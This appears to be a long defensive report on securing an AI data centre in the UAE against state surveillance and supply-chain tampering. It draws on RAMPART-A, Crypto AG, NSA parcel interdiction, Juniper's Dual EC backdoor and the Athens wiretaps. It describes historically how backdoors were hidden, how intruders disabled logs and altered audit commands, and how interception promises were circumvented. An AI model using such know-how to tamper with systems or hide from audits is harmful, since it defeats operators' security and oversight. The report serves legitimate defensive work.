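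Direct access makes official statistics on interception misleading. Vodafone receives no demands in countries with direct access, because the agencies there already have a permanent link. Italy led the 2014 figures with 605,601 requests for metadata, but a country with direct access could report none and intercept far more. Cottrell lists nine countries, including India, Egypt, Turkey and Qatar, that barred Vodafone from disclosing anything about wiretapping. IHRB notes that the authorities in Qatar told the company not to publish, although no law expressly prohibited it. A host that says it has never served a demand on a data centre may be showing restraint, or it may already have direct access.

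Direct access does not let a government read encrypted content. For that, it has to press whoever holds the keys, as several governments did with the phone maker BlackBerry. The link is also a target for hackers, who have taken over interception systems that operators built for the authorities.

### RAMPART-A

A host can share its access with another state. The best-documented arrangement is RAMPART-A, an NSA programme that began in 1992. According to the NSA's *RAMPART-A Project Overview* (2010), a leaked briefing, the partner country provides access to cables and houses American equipment, while the United States supplies the technology for transporting, processing and analysing the traffic. The two sides share the choice of targets and the results, and each promises not to use the site against the other. Another set of leaked slides, the NSA's *The Cryptologic Provider of Intelligence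 from Global High-Capacity Telecommunications Systems*, repeats that promise and adds "there ARE exceptions!" without explaining them.

By 2013 the NSA had set up at least 13 sites, nine of them active, according to documents that The Intercept published with the Danish newspaper Dagbladet Information. The programme cost about $170 million from 2011 to 2013 and gave the agency access to three terabits of data a second. Two terabytes of model weights would pass at that rate in under six seconds. The three largest sites drew on about 70 cables or networks. According to the 2010 briefing, the programme contributed to more than 9,000 intelligence reports in a year, about half of them based on no other source. The briefing was partly meant to promote the programme to colleagues, so it may overstate the programme's usefulness.

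Most partners hid the work behind a satellite listening station that they operated openly, and the NSA restricted knowledge of who the partners were and where they gave access. A company that asked the host's telecom regulator about such a site would probably have learned nothing.

The arrangement also made the promise hard for the partner to police. NSA staff set the search tasks in coordination with the partner, the equipment was American, and the traffic went back to NSA headquarters. To enforce the promise, a partner had to check the search terms or filter the traffic before handing it over. At one site, code-named FIREBIRD, the partner provided access without any NSA processing systems, but by 2010 the NSA was planning a second project at the same access point that would allow them.

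Snowden told the European Parliament in March 2014 that the NSA could get round these promises without breaking any of them. Denmark might let the agency tap a cable on condition that it did not search for Danes, and Germany might let it tap the same cable on condition that it did not search for Germans. The NSA could then collect the Germans' messages in Denmark and the Danes' in Germany. The Intercept named these two countries as likely hosts. The NSA declined to comment on the programme but said it worked with other nations "under specific and regulated conditions". It also ran taps without the host country's consent or knowledge, and no agreement with a host could protect against those.

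### What Germany and Denmark found when they checked

Both countries later investigated their cable partnerships with the NSA. In an operation called Eikonal, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, copied traffic from Deutsche Telekom's lines in Frankfurt from 2004 to 2008 and passed part of it to the NSA. The NSA supplied technology and search terms. The BND promised to remove Germans' communications first and to reject search terms that broke the two agencies' 2002 agreement, which allowed European targets only in narrow circumstances. It is unclear whether Eikonal was formally part of RAMPART-A, but the arrangement was much the same.

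A committee of inquiry of the Bundestag, the German parliament, questioned the people involved between 2014 and 2017. Deutsche Telekom had doubted that the operation was legal and wanted written reassurance from the Chancellery before it cooperated, much as the American telegraph companies had wanted it from Forrestal. The BND's filter could recognise a German telephone number by its country code, but an email address often gives no reliable sign of its owner's nationality. Many of the NSA's search terms were technical identifiers, and BND staff could not tell whose they were. Others were easy to recognise, including some that concerned the European aerospace companies EADS and Eurocopter.

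The German government appointed a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, to examine about 40,000 NSA search terms that the BND had rejected over roughly ten years of cooperation. The list covered much more than Eikonal. Graulich concluded in 2015 that the NSA had broken the agreement, above all by targeting European governments. Some of the terms had been in use for a time before the BND caught them. The government withheld the list from parliament to protect its relations with Washington, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016.

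In the committee's final report of 2017, the governing parties rejected the charge of mass surveillance but criticised the BND's internal controls, while the opposition considered the operation unlawful. In 2020, in a separate case, the Constitutional Court struck down much of the law on the BND's foreign surveillance and required independent oversight of the agency's cooperation with foreign services.

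The facts of the Danish case are less settled. In August 2020 the board that oversees Denmark's intelligence services criticised the military intelligence service, FE, after receiving material from a whistleblower, and the government suspended FE's head. In May 2021 the broadcaster DR and media in several other countries, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had used its cable access in Denmark to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway from 2012 to 2014, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. According to DR, FE had discovered this in a secret review of the NSA's search terms.

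A commission of inquiry cleared FE of the oversight board's main criticisms in December 2021. Its full report is secret, and its published conclusions about Danish conduct do not settle whom the NSA targeted. DR's account therefore remains contested. If it is correct, the NSA may still have kept its promise to Denmark, since Merkel is not Danish. Targeting her would be an example of the method Snowden had described.

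Promises like those in RAMPART-A protect only the citizens of the two states that make them, and this limitation matters more to an AI company than the broken agreement in Germany does. Neither promise would have protected an Indian lawyer whose prompt crossed Denmark, or a French AI company with servers there. The host may also have no duty to protect foreigners from its partner's interception. The European Court of Human Rights noted that a British tribunal had rejected Amnesty International's argument that Britain was obliged to prevent American interception. The court itself held by 12 votes to 5 that Britain's rules for requesting and receiving intercepted material from foreign agencies were adequate.

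### Promises about an AI site

Suppose the UAE promises an American company that nobody will interfere with its data hall in Abu Dhabi. The company can check what happens inside the hall by installing its own locks and cameras, counting the fibres that enter, and comparing every machine with an inventory. With a local lawyer's help, it can also check published law. But it cannot check whether somebody copies the traffic at the landing station in Fujairah, whether a telecom operator's employee has received a secret order, or whether an Emirati agency shares what it collects. No public record of Emirati cable interception compares with the British or German one. In 2019 The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that the UAE government used the messaging app ToTok to spy on the app's users. The app's makers denied this.

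The company should therefore assume that someone copies all traffic leaving the building, and rely as little as possible on the host's promises wherever it cannot check them. A promise about what happens inside the building can be worth having, because the company may notice if the host breaks it.

"Data embassy" laws are meant to turn such promises into legal obligations. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of essential state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises or search the data without Estonia's consent. A 2018 Bahraini decree extends beyond government records, letting data that foreign customers store in Bahrain remain under the law of their home state. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would create one type of site for foreign governments and two others where companies could host data under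 a foreign country's law.

For an AI company, such a law would mainly limit what the host can do openly. The police could not search the site with an ordinary warrant, and a local court could not order the operator to hand over customers' prompts. This would help against the first forms of access, but the protection would normally end at the boundary of the site or with the stored data, leaving the cable outside exposed. It also would not stop a secret operation. The Soviet Union built listening devices into the structure of a new American embassy in Moscow, even though embassies had long been inviolable. If the immunity rests on a treaty, the company also depends on its own government to enforce it, and that government may have more important business with the host at the time.

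### Allegations about Gulf firms and China

American officials have worried less about Emirati eavesdropping than about Gulf companies passing technology to China. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that intelligence agencies had warned that American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42, the company building Stargate UAE. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42, alleging links to Chinese military companies. G42 denied the links. It has also said that it sold its Chinese investments and removed Huawei's equipment.

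No public evidence has settled the matter. Washington has since approved exports of advanced chips to G42, which suggests that it considers the risk acceptable or manageable, but doesn't show that the earlier reports were false. The public allegations concern technology and business ties, not access to an American company's model weights. They still matter when deciding whether to put weights in Abu Dhabi, because a landlord that is also loyal to a partner could give that partner physical access without any formal agreement between governments.

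Company registers may show an assessor who owns a supplier, and a site visit can show whether the Huawei equipment has actually been removed. Neither would reveal whether an engineer has privately explained the layout of the cooling or the network. The company should limit what the landlord's staff can see and touch, whether or not it believes the allegations.

### The host's own worry about American law

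The UAE has reason to ask the same questions of the United States. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the NSA has acknowledged two programmes that depend on American companies. Under PRISM, the government obtained communications from internet companies with the approval of a special court. Upstream let the government collect data from cables and infrastructure belonging to American telecom companies, with broad access to foreigners' communications in particular. The NSA's slides list PRISM among its "corporate" programmes, next to the RAMPART-A partnerships. In 2024 Congress expanded the range of companies that the government could order to help with this kind of surveillance to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

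Ordinary criminal investigators can also obtain data stored abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers of communications and remote computing services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. An AI company that answers customers' prompts probably falls under the Act. The Act gives providers a special procedure for contesting an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States. By 2025 only Britain and Australia had agreements in force. Where there is no agreement, a provider can still ask a judge to weigh the conflict, but the result is less certain.

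In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that this had never happened. An Emirati ministry that sends prompts to a model run by OpenAI and Oracle in Abu Dhabi is in a similar position. Keeping the servers in the UAE protects its prompts from a cable tap elsewhere, but not from an American court order to the operator.

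The two concerns can call for opposing design choices. The American company wants to keep Emirati staff away from the weights, so it prefers to administer the machines from home. But doing more of the administration from home gives the company more control over the ministry's prompts, which puts more of the ministry's data within reach of an American order. The parties could reduce this conflict by letting the ministry hold the keys to its stored data while the company holds the keys to the weights. Some conflict would remain because the model still has to process prompts in readable form.

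### Questions for the host

An assessor should put the questions below to the host government, the landlord and the telecom operator separately, because each may be required to keep secrets from the others. The quality of their answers will vary.

| Question | Reply that proves little | Reply that counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who can authorise the interception of a foreign company's traffic? | "All interception here is lawful" | The text of the law, and published reports in which an independent body has found fault with the agencies |
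| Who can demand decryption keys, and from whom? | "We would never ask for them" | A local lawyer's opinion, and proof that no employee in the country can use the keys |
| What does the telecom operator's licence require? | The operator's summary | The licence with its annexes |
| Can an agency start a tap without the operator's help? | A low number of recorded demands | A written description of how taps start, and an inspection of the equipment rooms |
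| May local staff tell headquarters about a secret order? | The country manager's assurance | The secrecy rules themselves, and a system in which one local employee cannot comply alone |
| Does another state have equipment or staff at the landing stations? | A denial | Hardly any reply would do; the company should assume that it does |
| Who can enter the data hall? | A general promise of inviolability | A ratified agreement, and door records that match the company's own cameras |
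| Which foreign companies own, supply or maintain the site? | "Those ties have ended" | Ownership records, and an inventory that the company has compared with the machines on the floor |
| What can the operator's home state demand? | "The data never leaves the country" | A legal opinion from the home state, and a list of who can read prompts and logs |

A host may refuse to answer some of these questions for ordinary reasons of national security, as the United States or Britain would. A refusal is not evidence of interception, but the company should design the site as though the answer were unfavourable. It should also ask again whenever the government, the landlord or the telecom operator changes. Forrestal warned the telegraph companies that his assurances might not hold under a new government, and in 1949 they asked his successor for new ones.

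## Vetting the equipment and its suppliers

A company can put its own locks and cameras on a data hall in Abu Dhabi, but other companies made almost everything inside. If someone altered a machine before it arrived, the company will install it behind those locks and trust it. States have done this by secretly owning a manufacturer in one well-documented case and by opening parcels on their way to the buyer in another. In a third, an intruder changed the software at the manufacturer, and nobody has publicly identified the intruder for certain.

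### Crypto AG

During the Cold War, more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. From 1970 the company secretly belonged to the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. Miller (2020) exposed the operation in the Washington Post article *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, using leaked internal histories from both agencies. American and German officials did not dispute that the histories were authentic, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed the foreign ownership.

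The full article, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, reports that the two agencies paid about $5.75 million for Crypto AG and hid the purchase through a Liechtenstein law firm. The company made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everybody else. The weakened machines did encrypt messages, but in a way that the NSA could break, sometimes in seconds instead of months. A rigged machine was useful only if the agencies could also intercept its messages, by radio or from a cable.

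Testing would not have protected most buyers. According to the German history, the agencies required each weakness to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as a mistake if anyone found it. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War of 1982. Crypto AG sent its scientific adviser, Kjell-Ove Widman, who was secretly working with the agencies. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but resumed buying almost immediately afterwards.

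The company's own engineers, who could study the designs, did notice. Two of them, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, concluded that they could break one model by comparing only 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. Another, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired the machines in Syria on his own initiative. The chief executive fired him after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic.

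The BND feared exposure and sold its share to the CIA for $17 million in 1993. The CIA continued alone until 2018, when it sold off the company's assets, according to current and former officials. By then ordinary phones and websites offered strong encryption, and few governments needed a specialist supplier.

The parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services (GPDel) conducted the Swiss inquiry. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Swiss intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. Swiss intelligence later obtained technical details with the Americans' consent, so that it could read the messages too. GPDel therefore held the Swiss authorities jointly responsible. It found the cooperation legal, but criticised the service for hiding it from successive defence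 ministers. In 1994 and 1995, Swiss police tried to establish who owned the company, but gave up without an answer.

Prosecutors later dropped a criminal case over the company's export licences because they found no breach of the law, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland closes investigation into CIA-linked encryption firm*. Swiss law therefore did not protect foreign customers who had trusted Swiss neutrality.

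Switzerland's own machines were sound. GPDel attributes this partly to the authorities' ability to check and even influence the designs, which was possible only with a supplier that developed and built its machines in the country. It concluded that the government should buy encryption only from domestic companies that are demonstrably in Swiss hands. Its own findings cast some doubt on this advice. Crypto AG appeared to be such a company, and the police could not find out that it wasn't. Another firm, which GPDel does not name, sold insecure machines to the Swiss administration, including the intelligence services. Having experts who could examine a design helped Switzerland more than where the supplier was based.

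### Parcels opened on the way

An agency can also alter equipment in transit without involving the manufacturer. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a leaked internal newsletter article that became public in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed hidden "beacon implants", repacked the equipment and sent it on. The author, who headed the unit responsible, called these operations among the most productive of the NSA's hacking division. The author had reason to boast, but the article also reports a specific success, in which an implant made contact after several months.

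The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* (2019) identifies the target as Syria's state telecom company. The NSA had learned that the company was ordering equipment for its internet backbone. Mobile phone traffic crossed the same backbone, so the altered device unexpectedly let the agency collect records of whom subscribers called, when, and where they were. A 2013 slide describes another operation, in which the NSA intercepted a Chinese manufacturer's equipment bound for a network that carried classified calls. The agency attributed its success to its detailed knowledge of how the target bought hardware.

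An order book is therefore worth protecting. A buyer can order through an intermediary, ship to an unrelated address, or pick machines at random from a supplier's stock, so that nobody knows in advance which machine will go to which customer. Cisco, which provides network security for Stargate UAE, said in 2015 that it had shipped some equipment to decoy addresses for sensitive customers. These methods work best for a few small boxes. An AI company that orders thousands of specialised servers for a well-known campus can hardly disguise where they are going.

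Tracked delivery helps with larger shipments. A device in the crate can record its route, and numbered seals can reveal a careless opening. But the host state's customs officers may lawfully hold a shipment for two days, and the tracker won't show whether the crate was waiting in a queue or being tampered with in a workshop. The NSA's newsletter includes a photograph of staff carefully opening intercepted packages, and an agency that does this regularly has probably learned to replace a seal. A company can reduce the risk by having an employee accompany the few machines that matter most, such as those that will hold encryption keys.

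Spare parts need the same care. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) write that short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance in shared data centres and constantly swap servers. They warn that a technician with regular access could replace an ordinary component with an altered one. If a company escorts its first delivery but then lets the landlord order replacement power supplies, it protects the hall for only the first few months.

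### Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. Organisations used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between their offices, much as an AI company might between two data centres. The code first shipped in September 2012 (Caudill, 2015). Customers had been installing it from Juniper itself for more than three years, so checking that the software came from the manufacturer would not have exposed the code.

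One change let anyone who knew about it log in as an administrator, and the other let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic without touching the device. ScreenOS generated the random numbers for its encryption keys with a method called Dual EC. Whoever chooses the fixed constant in this method can keep a matching secret number. With that number and a short sample of the generator's output, they can predict what it will produce next, including the material for the keys. Juniper had chosen its own constant, and the intruder replaced it with another, according to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016). Both constants would look like long strings of meaningless digits to an engineer reading the code.

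Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues analysed the software independently in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* and found that the weakness was older than the intrusion. Since 2008, anyone who controlled the constant could have decrypted the traffic. Juniper had said in 2013 that a second random number generator guarded against this, but a programming error meant its output was never used. The researchers put their own constant into a real NetScreen device and decrypted a recorded session, which established how the change worked and that it was practical to exploit.

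It is much less certain who altered the code. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* refers only to "unknown attackers". PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* summarises later reporting by Bloomberg, which relied on documents from Juniper's internal review and on unnamed employees. According to that account, the Chinese state-sponsored group APT5 made the change in 2012. The employees also said that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon tied some contracts to it. The Department of Defense declined to discuss the relationship. Forensic analysis supports the finding that the code was altered, but the claims about China and the Pentagon rest on Bloomberg's reporting. No public evidence shows whose traffic the intruder read, if anyone's.

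### Huawei and Supermicro

Britain has examined a suspected supplier more openly than any other country has. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff studied the source code of the equipment it supplied to British networks. A board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, oversaw the work and published annual reports.

The board's 2019 report gave only limited assurance and described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board also could not confirm that the source code its experts had read matched the software running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building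 the software was too disorderly to reproduce.

This official record shows poor engineering, but it neither proves nor rules out sabotage. Crypto AG's owners wanted their weaknesses to look like mistakes, and a deliberate weakness would be easy to hide in software already full of mistakes. Any state that finds an accidental flaw can also exploit it, even one with no influence over Huawei. In 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it relied on, so the centre could no longer vouch for the replacements.

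The Supermicro dispute offers even less public evidence. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese military operatives had put tiny spy chips on Supermicro's server boards at the factory, reaching more than 30 American companies. It cited 17 unnamed sources. The companies denied it, the American and British cyber security authorities said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and two of the story's named sources were publicly sceptical. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and repeated the allegation in 2021, but nobody has published an analysis of any of the alleged chips.

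Nobody can confirm Bloomberg's story without an altered board, and the absence of one is only moderate evidence against it. A classified American intelligence estimate from 2009, published by The Intercept, said that victims were unwilling to report such attacks and that the technology to detect them reliably did not exist. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who dismissed the story, said the attack it described would have worked.

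A buyer doesn't need proof to avoid a supplier. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected, correctly, that it had ties to the West. A company with a good alternative loses little by acting on a similar suspicion, but if the alternative is more expensive or worse, it should ask for better evidence first. Whichever supplier it chooses, it still has to examine the equipment. Many customers had no such suspicion of Juniper, an American company, but its equipment was compromised anyway.

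### What an AI data centre buys

An altered machine is most dangerous where data is unencrypted or keys are stored. Weaver proposed reducing the number of components that have to be trustworthy, ideally to just the central processor, so that the rest of a computer could come from anywhere. A data hall cannot go that far, because AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models, also process unencrypted weights and prompts. But the idea is still a good guide to which components to spend money on checking.

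| Purchase | What an altered one could do | Checks worth paying for | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Leak weights and prompts | Security features in the contract; tests on a random sample | A change at the chip factory may pass every test |
| Servers | Give an outsider control beneath the operating system | Comparison of built-in software with the maker's version; X-rays of some boards | Many components to examine; the maker's version may itself be altered |
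| Switches and optical equipment | Copy, divert or block traffic | Encryption before data reaches them; tracked delivery | Operators leave internal traffic unencrypted; metadata stays visible |
| Encryptors between sites | Make encrypted traffic readable | Design review; two in a row from independent suppliers | The suppliers share an owner or a flawed component |
| Power and cooling controls | Stop or damage the machines | A separate network; manual overrides | A maintenance contractor connects them to the internet |

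Power and cooling equipment is easy to overlook because it holds no customer data. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich warn in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that attackers could alter cables, cooling or power systems before installation. They consider components made in China especially risky and note that AI data centres currently depend on some of them. Equipment sold under an American brand may still contain Chinese parts.

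Subcontracting makes it harder to see who supplies the equipment. According to an NSA briefing published by The Intercept, Mitsubishi won the contract for a 2008 upgrade of TAT-14, a transatlantic cable that carried defence industry traffic. Mitsubishi passed the work to Huawei, which installed its own router. The briefing shows what the NSA feared, but does not prove that China tapped the cable. A customer who checked only the main contractor would have found a Japanese company and missed Huawei's role.

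Nationality is also a weak test because, as the 2009 estimate warned, even a successful ban on foreign equipment would leave openings for front companies and insiders. Germany's BND had set up several front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components, according to an internal American intelligence wiki. The buyer has to find out who owns a supplier, where it designs and assembles its products, and who can send software updates.

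### What the SL5 draft asks for

The hardware specialist Joe FitzPatrick told The Intercept that most organisations have weaknesses that are cheaper to exploit than their supply chain. The NSA reserved supply-chain operations for isolated or complex networks. A company that has not finished SL3 should usually fix its passwords and software first. At SL5 the attacker has the money and patience to alter hardware, and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has a separate group of controls for the supply chain. Many of these controls refer to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft is most specific about accelerators and encryptors.

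A buyer of accelerators should negotiate security features with the chip company years before delivery, while engineers are still designing the chip, because nobody can add them afterwards. Even an American AI company needs to be a very large customer before a chip company will change a design for it. The chip company should also protect against tampering during design, manufacture and assembly. Thiergart and colleagues accept that an attacker who modifies a chip at the factory could bypass every other protection, and a buyer in Abu Dhabi would struggle to verify what happened at the factory.

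Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample of the accelerators. The tests should confirm that the server cannot read the chip's protected memory, that the chip gives a valid attestation, and that it rejects software without an approved signature.

Sampling can reveal a problem with a whole production run, but it is poor at finding a few altered accelerators. Suppose 10,000 accelerators arrive and the company tests 100 at random. If someone altered 100 of them at the factory, the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 would raise this to about 95%. If someone intercepted a single crate and altered five, a sample of 100 would include one only about 5% of the time. These figures assume that testing an altered accelerator always reveals the alteration. The draft's tests check whether security features work as specified. Crypto AG's machines did,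 so they would have passed such tests despite being compromised.

Thiergart and colleagues also ask for physical inspection of critical hardware, before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, analysis of materials and electrical measurements. X-rays can work well, as they did on the altered office equipment at the American embassy in Moscow. But the inspector needs a machine known to be clean for comparison. FitzPatrick said that a server has hundreds of active components, and that only destructive testing against such a reference could fully establish that it was clean. He called defining the reference "difficult to impossible". Physical inspection would also have missed the Juniper change, which existed only in software.

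The buyer should keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how much damage each could do, and reassess them continually. It should write its security requirements into subcontracts and examine suppliers several steps back in the supply chain. These measures depend on suppliers telling the truth about themselves. An inventory would have listed Crypto AG as a Swiss company with a long record and satisfied customers, even while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it.

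The draft asks for several suppliers wherever the market allows, and separately for two encryptors from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every connection between sites. The paired encryptors improve secrecy, but using several suppliers can weaken it. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. An eavesdropper has to defeat both encryptors, and the chance that both suppliers are compromised is one in 400. But if the company splits its hall between two makes of server and both halves hold the weights, a thief needs only one compromised make. The chance of that is nearly 10%, about twice the chance with a single supplier. Buying from two makers still protects against shortages and against a fault that stops every machine of one make, but it should not count as protection for the weights.

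The calculation for encryptors also depends on the suppliers being independent. After the BND left Crypto AG, the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption company and propped up a third, according to former officials quoted in the Daily Herald. A government that bought from two of the three to be safe would have gained nothing. Two honest makers could also use the same flawed component. Dual EC, for example, was an official standard that any manufacturer could adopt. A buyer should therefore ask each maker who owns it and where its random numbers come from.

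### The American measure on Chinese equipment

The US Commerce Department can legally restrict technology from foreign adversaries, and it drafted a measure to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres. The Trump administration shelved the measure in early 2026, along with other restrictions on Chinese technology, according to Shah and Feldman. They say the administration wanted to avoid antagonising Beijing after a confrontation over rare earths a few months earlier. China dominates the supply of these metals, which many electronic products need.

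The measure concerned data centres in the United States, so it would not have covered the hall in Abu Dhabi. It could still have helped foreign sites, because manufacturers that had to find other sources of parts for American customers might have offered the same products elsewhere. Without it, each company has to make its own list of acceptable suppliers and pay any extra cost alone.

To reach foreign sites, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich propose that the Commerce Department first map which components come from China, then discourage their use through a domestic rule and through conditions on AI chip exports. Export conditions now have less reach in the UAE, because the July rule leaves many buyers there without a licence to which the department could attach a condition on cooling controls or switches. The department could still write such conditions into the approvals that other buyers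 need and into the terms on which G42 applies again in 2027.

Excluding China may also delay construction or leave the buyer dependent on one remaining supplier if few other factories make a part. Replacing controls that only report a temperature, on a network with no outside connection, is hardly worth a year's delay. The case for replacing encryptors and server management chips is much stronger, because they can give someone remote control of a machine.

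### American hardware from a foreign buyer's position

An Emirati ministry that uses Stargate UAE can apply Washington's reasoning about Chinese equipment to American equipment. When the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the NSA's newsletter, he argued that the United States had been doing what it accused China of doing, according to the Benton Institute's *How the NSA tampers with US-made Internet routers*. The Gulf has some experience of the risk, since Saudi Arabia, a partner of the United States, was Crypto AG's biggest customer in 1981.

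The public evidence of deliberate tampering is stronger against the United States than against China, partly because Snowden copied American documents and nobody has leaked a comparable Chinese collection. The evidence is therefore a poor guide to which country tampers more, but it does show that friendly relations with Washington do not guarantee protection. Crypto AG's owners read the messages of NATO members including Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. The same worry now extends to AI chips. Chinese authorities have questioned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, which the company denies.

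The UAE cannot adopt Switzerland's remedy because it has no domestic maker of advanced accelerators. If it bought Chinese chips, the ministry would have to worry about a different government, and the country might lose access to American chips. Britain's treatment of Huawei is a more practical model. As a large customer, the UAE could ask American suppliers to let its experts read their source code, and to prove that the same code runs on the delivered machines. Britain never obtained that proof for most of Huawei's equipment, so the UAE should make it a condition of purchase. American companies may refuse, since a foreign agency that studies their code for flaws could also exploit the ones it finds.

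The American company and the Emirati side can protect traffic between sites without trusting each other. Each chooses one encryptor and keeps the keys to it, and the Emirati side buys from a supplier with no American owner. All traffic passes through both devices. If either one is secure, an eavesdropper on the cable cannot read the traffic, even if the other contains a backdoor for the government that backed it.

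No such arrangement exists inside the accelerator, where the ministry's prompts and the company's weights are unencrypted in a chip that one American company designed. The ministry can have a laboratory it trusts test samples of the chip, and it can keep its most sensitive questions off the system.

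## Limiting access functions built into the system

The NSA had to open parcels and Juniper's intruder had to rewrite code to get the access they wanted, but some equipment has access functions built in. Telephone exchanges have a function for tapping calls, servers have one for controlling them remotely, and many AI services run software that scans users' prompts for misuse. These functions have legitimate purposes, but an intruder who gains control of them can use them too.

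### The Athens wiretaps

In the Ericsson exchanges that Vodafone Greece used, lawful interception needed two pieces of software. One copied calls inside the exchange and sent the copies to the police. The other let Vodafone's staff enter each court-approved tap and kept a record of it. An auditor could compare the taps in the exchange with this record, and a tap with no matching entry was probably illegal.

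Vodafone had not bought the interception option. *The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article by Prevelakis and Spinellis that draws on testimony to the Greek parliament, reports that an upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying software anyway, without the form for ordering taps or the record of them. The company's exchanges could then tap its customers, and it had no ordinary way to notice if they did.

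In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed their own program in three exchanges. They added a fourth in October. The program altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in an exchange. It started taps directly and kept its list of targets in a hidden part of the memory. Whenever a target made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy to one of 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered. The network encrypted calls between a handset and the nearest base station, but not inside the exchanges, so the copies were unencrypted.

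The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, and it is unclear how many calls anyone listened to.

The program also altered the commands that Vodafone's engineers would have used to look for it, so they could not rely on the exchange's own reports to tell whether it was compromised. The program did not appear in the list of running software, and Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it falsified the checksums, short codes that reveal whether someone has changed a file. The intruders could also use a disguised command to switch off the exchange's log and the alarm that would have reported that the log was off.

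A faulty update exposed the operation. On 24 January 2005 the intruders installed a new version of their program that stopped some text messages from reaching their recipients. The exchange reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers examined copies of its memory that the exchange had saved at regular intervals, found the list of tapped numbers, and reconstructed a program equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. They told Vodafone what they had found on 4 March.

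Vodafone isolated the program three days later, and its chief executive had it removed the next day. Prevelakis and Spinellis believe that this almost certainly alerted the intruders, who could then switch off their phones before the police located them. But their timeline shows no calls by the intruders' phones from 4 March onward, the day Ericsson reported its findings, so the intruders may have been warned earlier. Costas Tsalikidis, who ran Vodafone's network planning, died on 9 March, apparently by suicide. Nobody has established a connection between his death and the taps.

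More evidence disappeared during the investigation. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers through which staff reached the exchanges. The upgrade wiped the access logs, which Vodafone had not backed up. It later destroyed the visitors' books for the period of the faulty update because their six-month retention period had ended. A state report found that the last person to use the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge, so those books might have included that person's name. The exchanges' own logs went back only five days because they shared disk space with billing data. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

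In 2007 it was still unclear who was responsible. Greek investigators later traced some of the intruders' phones to the American embassy, and in 2015 a Greek magistrate issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer who had worked there. The same year The Intercept, citing leaked documents and former intelligence officials, reported that the NSA had set up the taps with Greek consent to protect the Olympics and had kept using them afterwards. No court has tested this account. If it is right, the intruder initially had Greek permission, and nobody on the Greek side checked that the access ended with the Games.

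### Salt Typhoon

The Salt Typhoon hackers reached similar functions in the United States. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The Wall Street Journal had reported a month earlier that the hackers had reached the systems that operators use to carry out such orders.

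These systems are valuable to a foreign intelligence service even if it never listens to a call, because they can show whom the FBI is watching, perhaps including the service's own agents. The official statement establishes that the hackers copied such information, but not that they used the wiretap function to listen to anyone.

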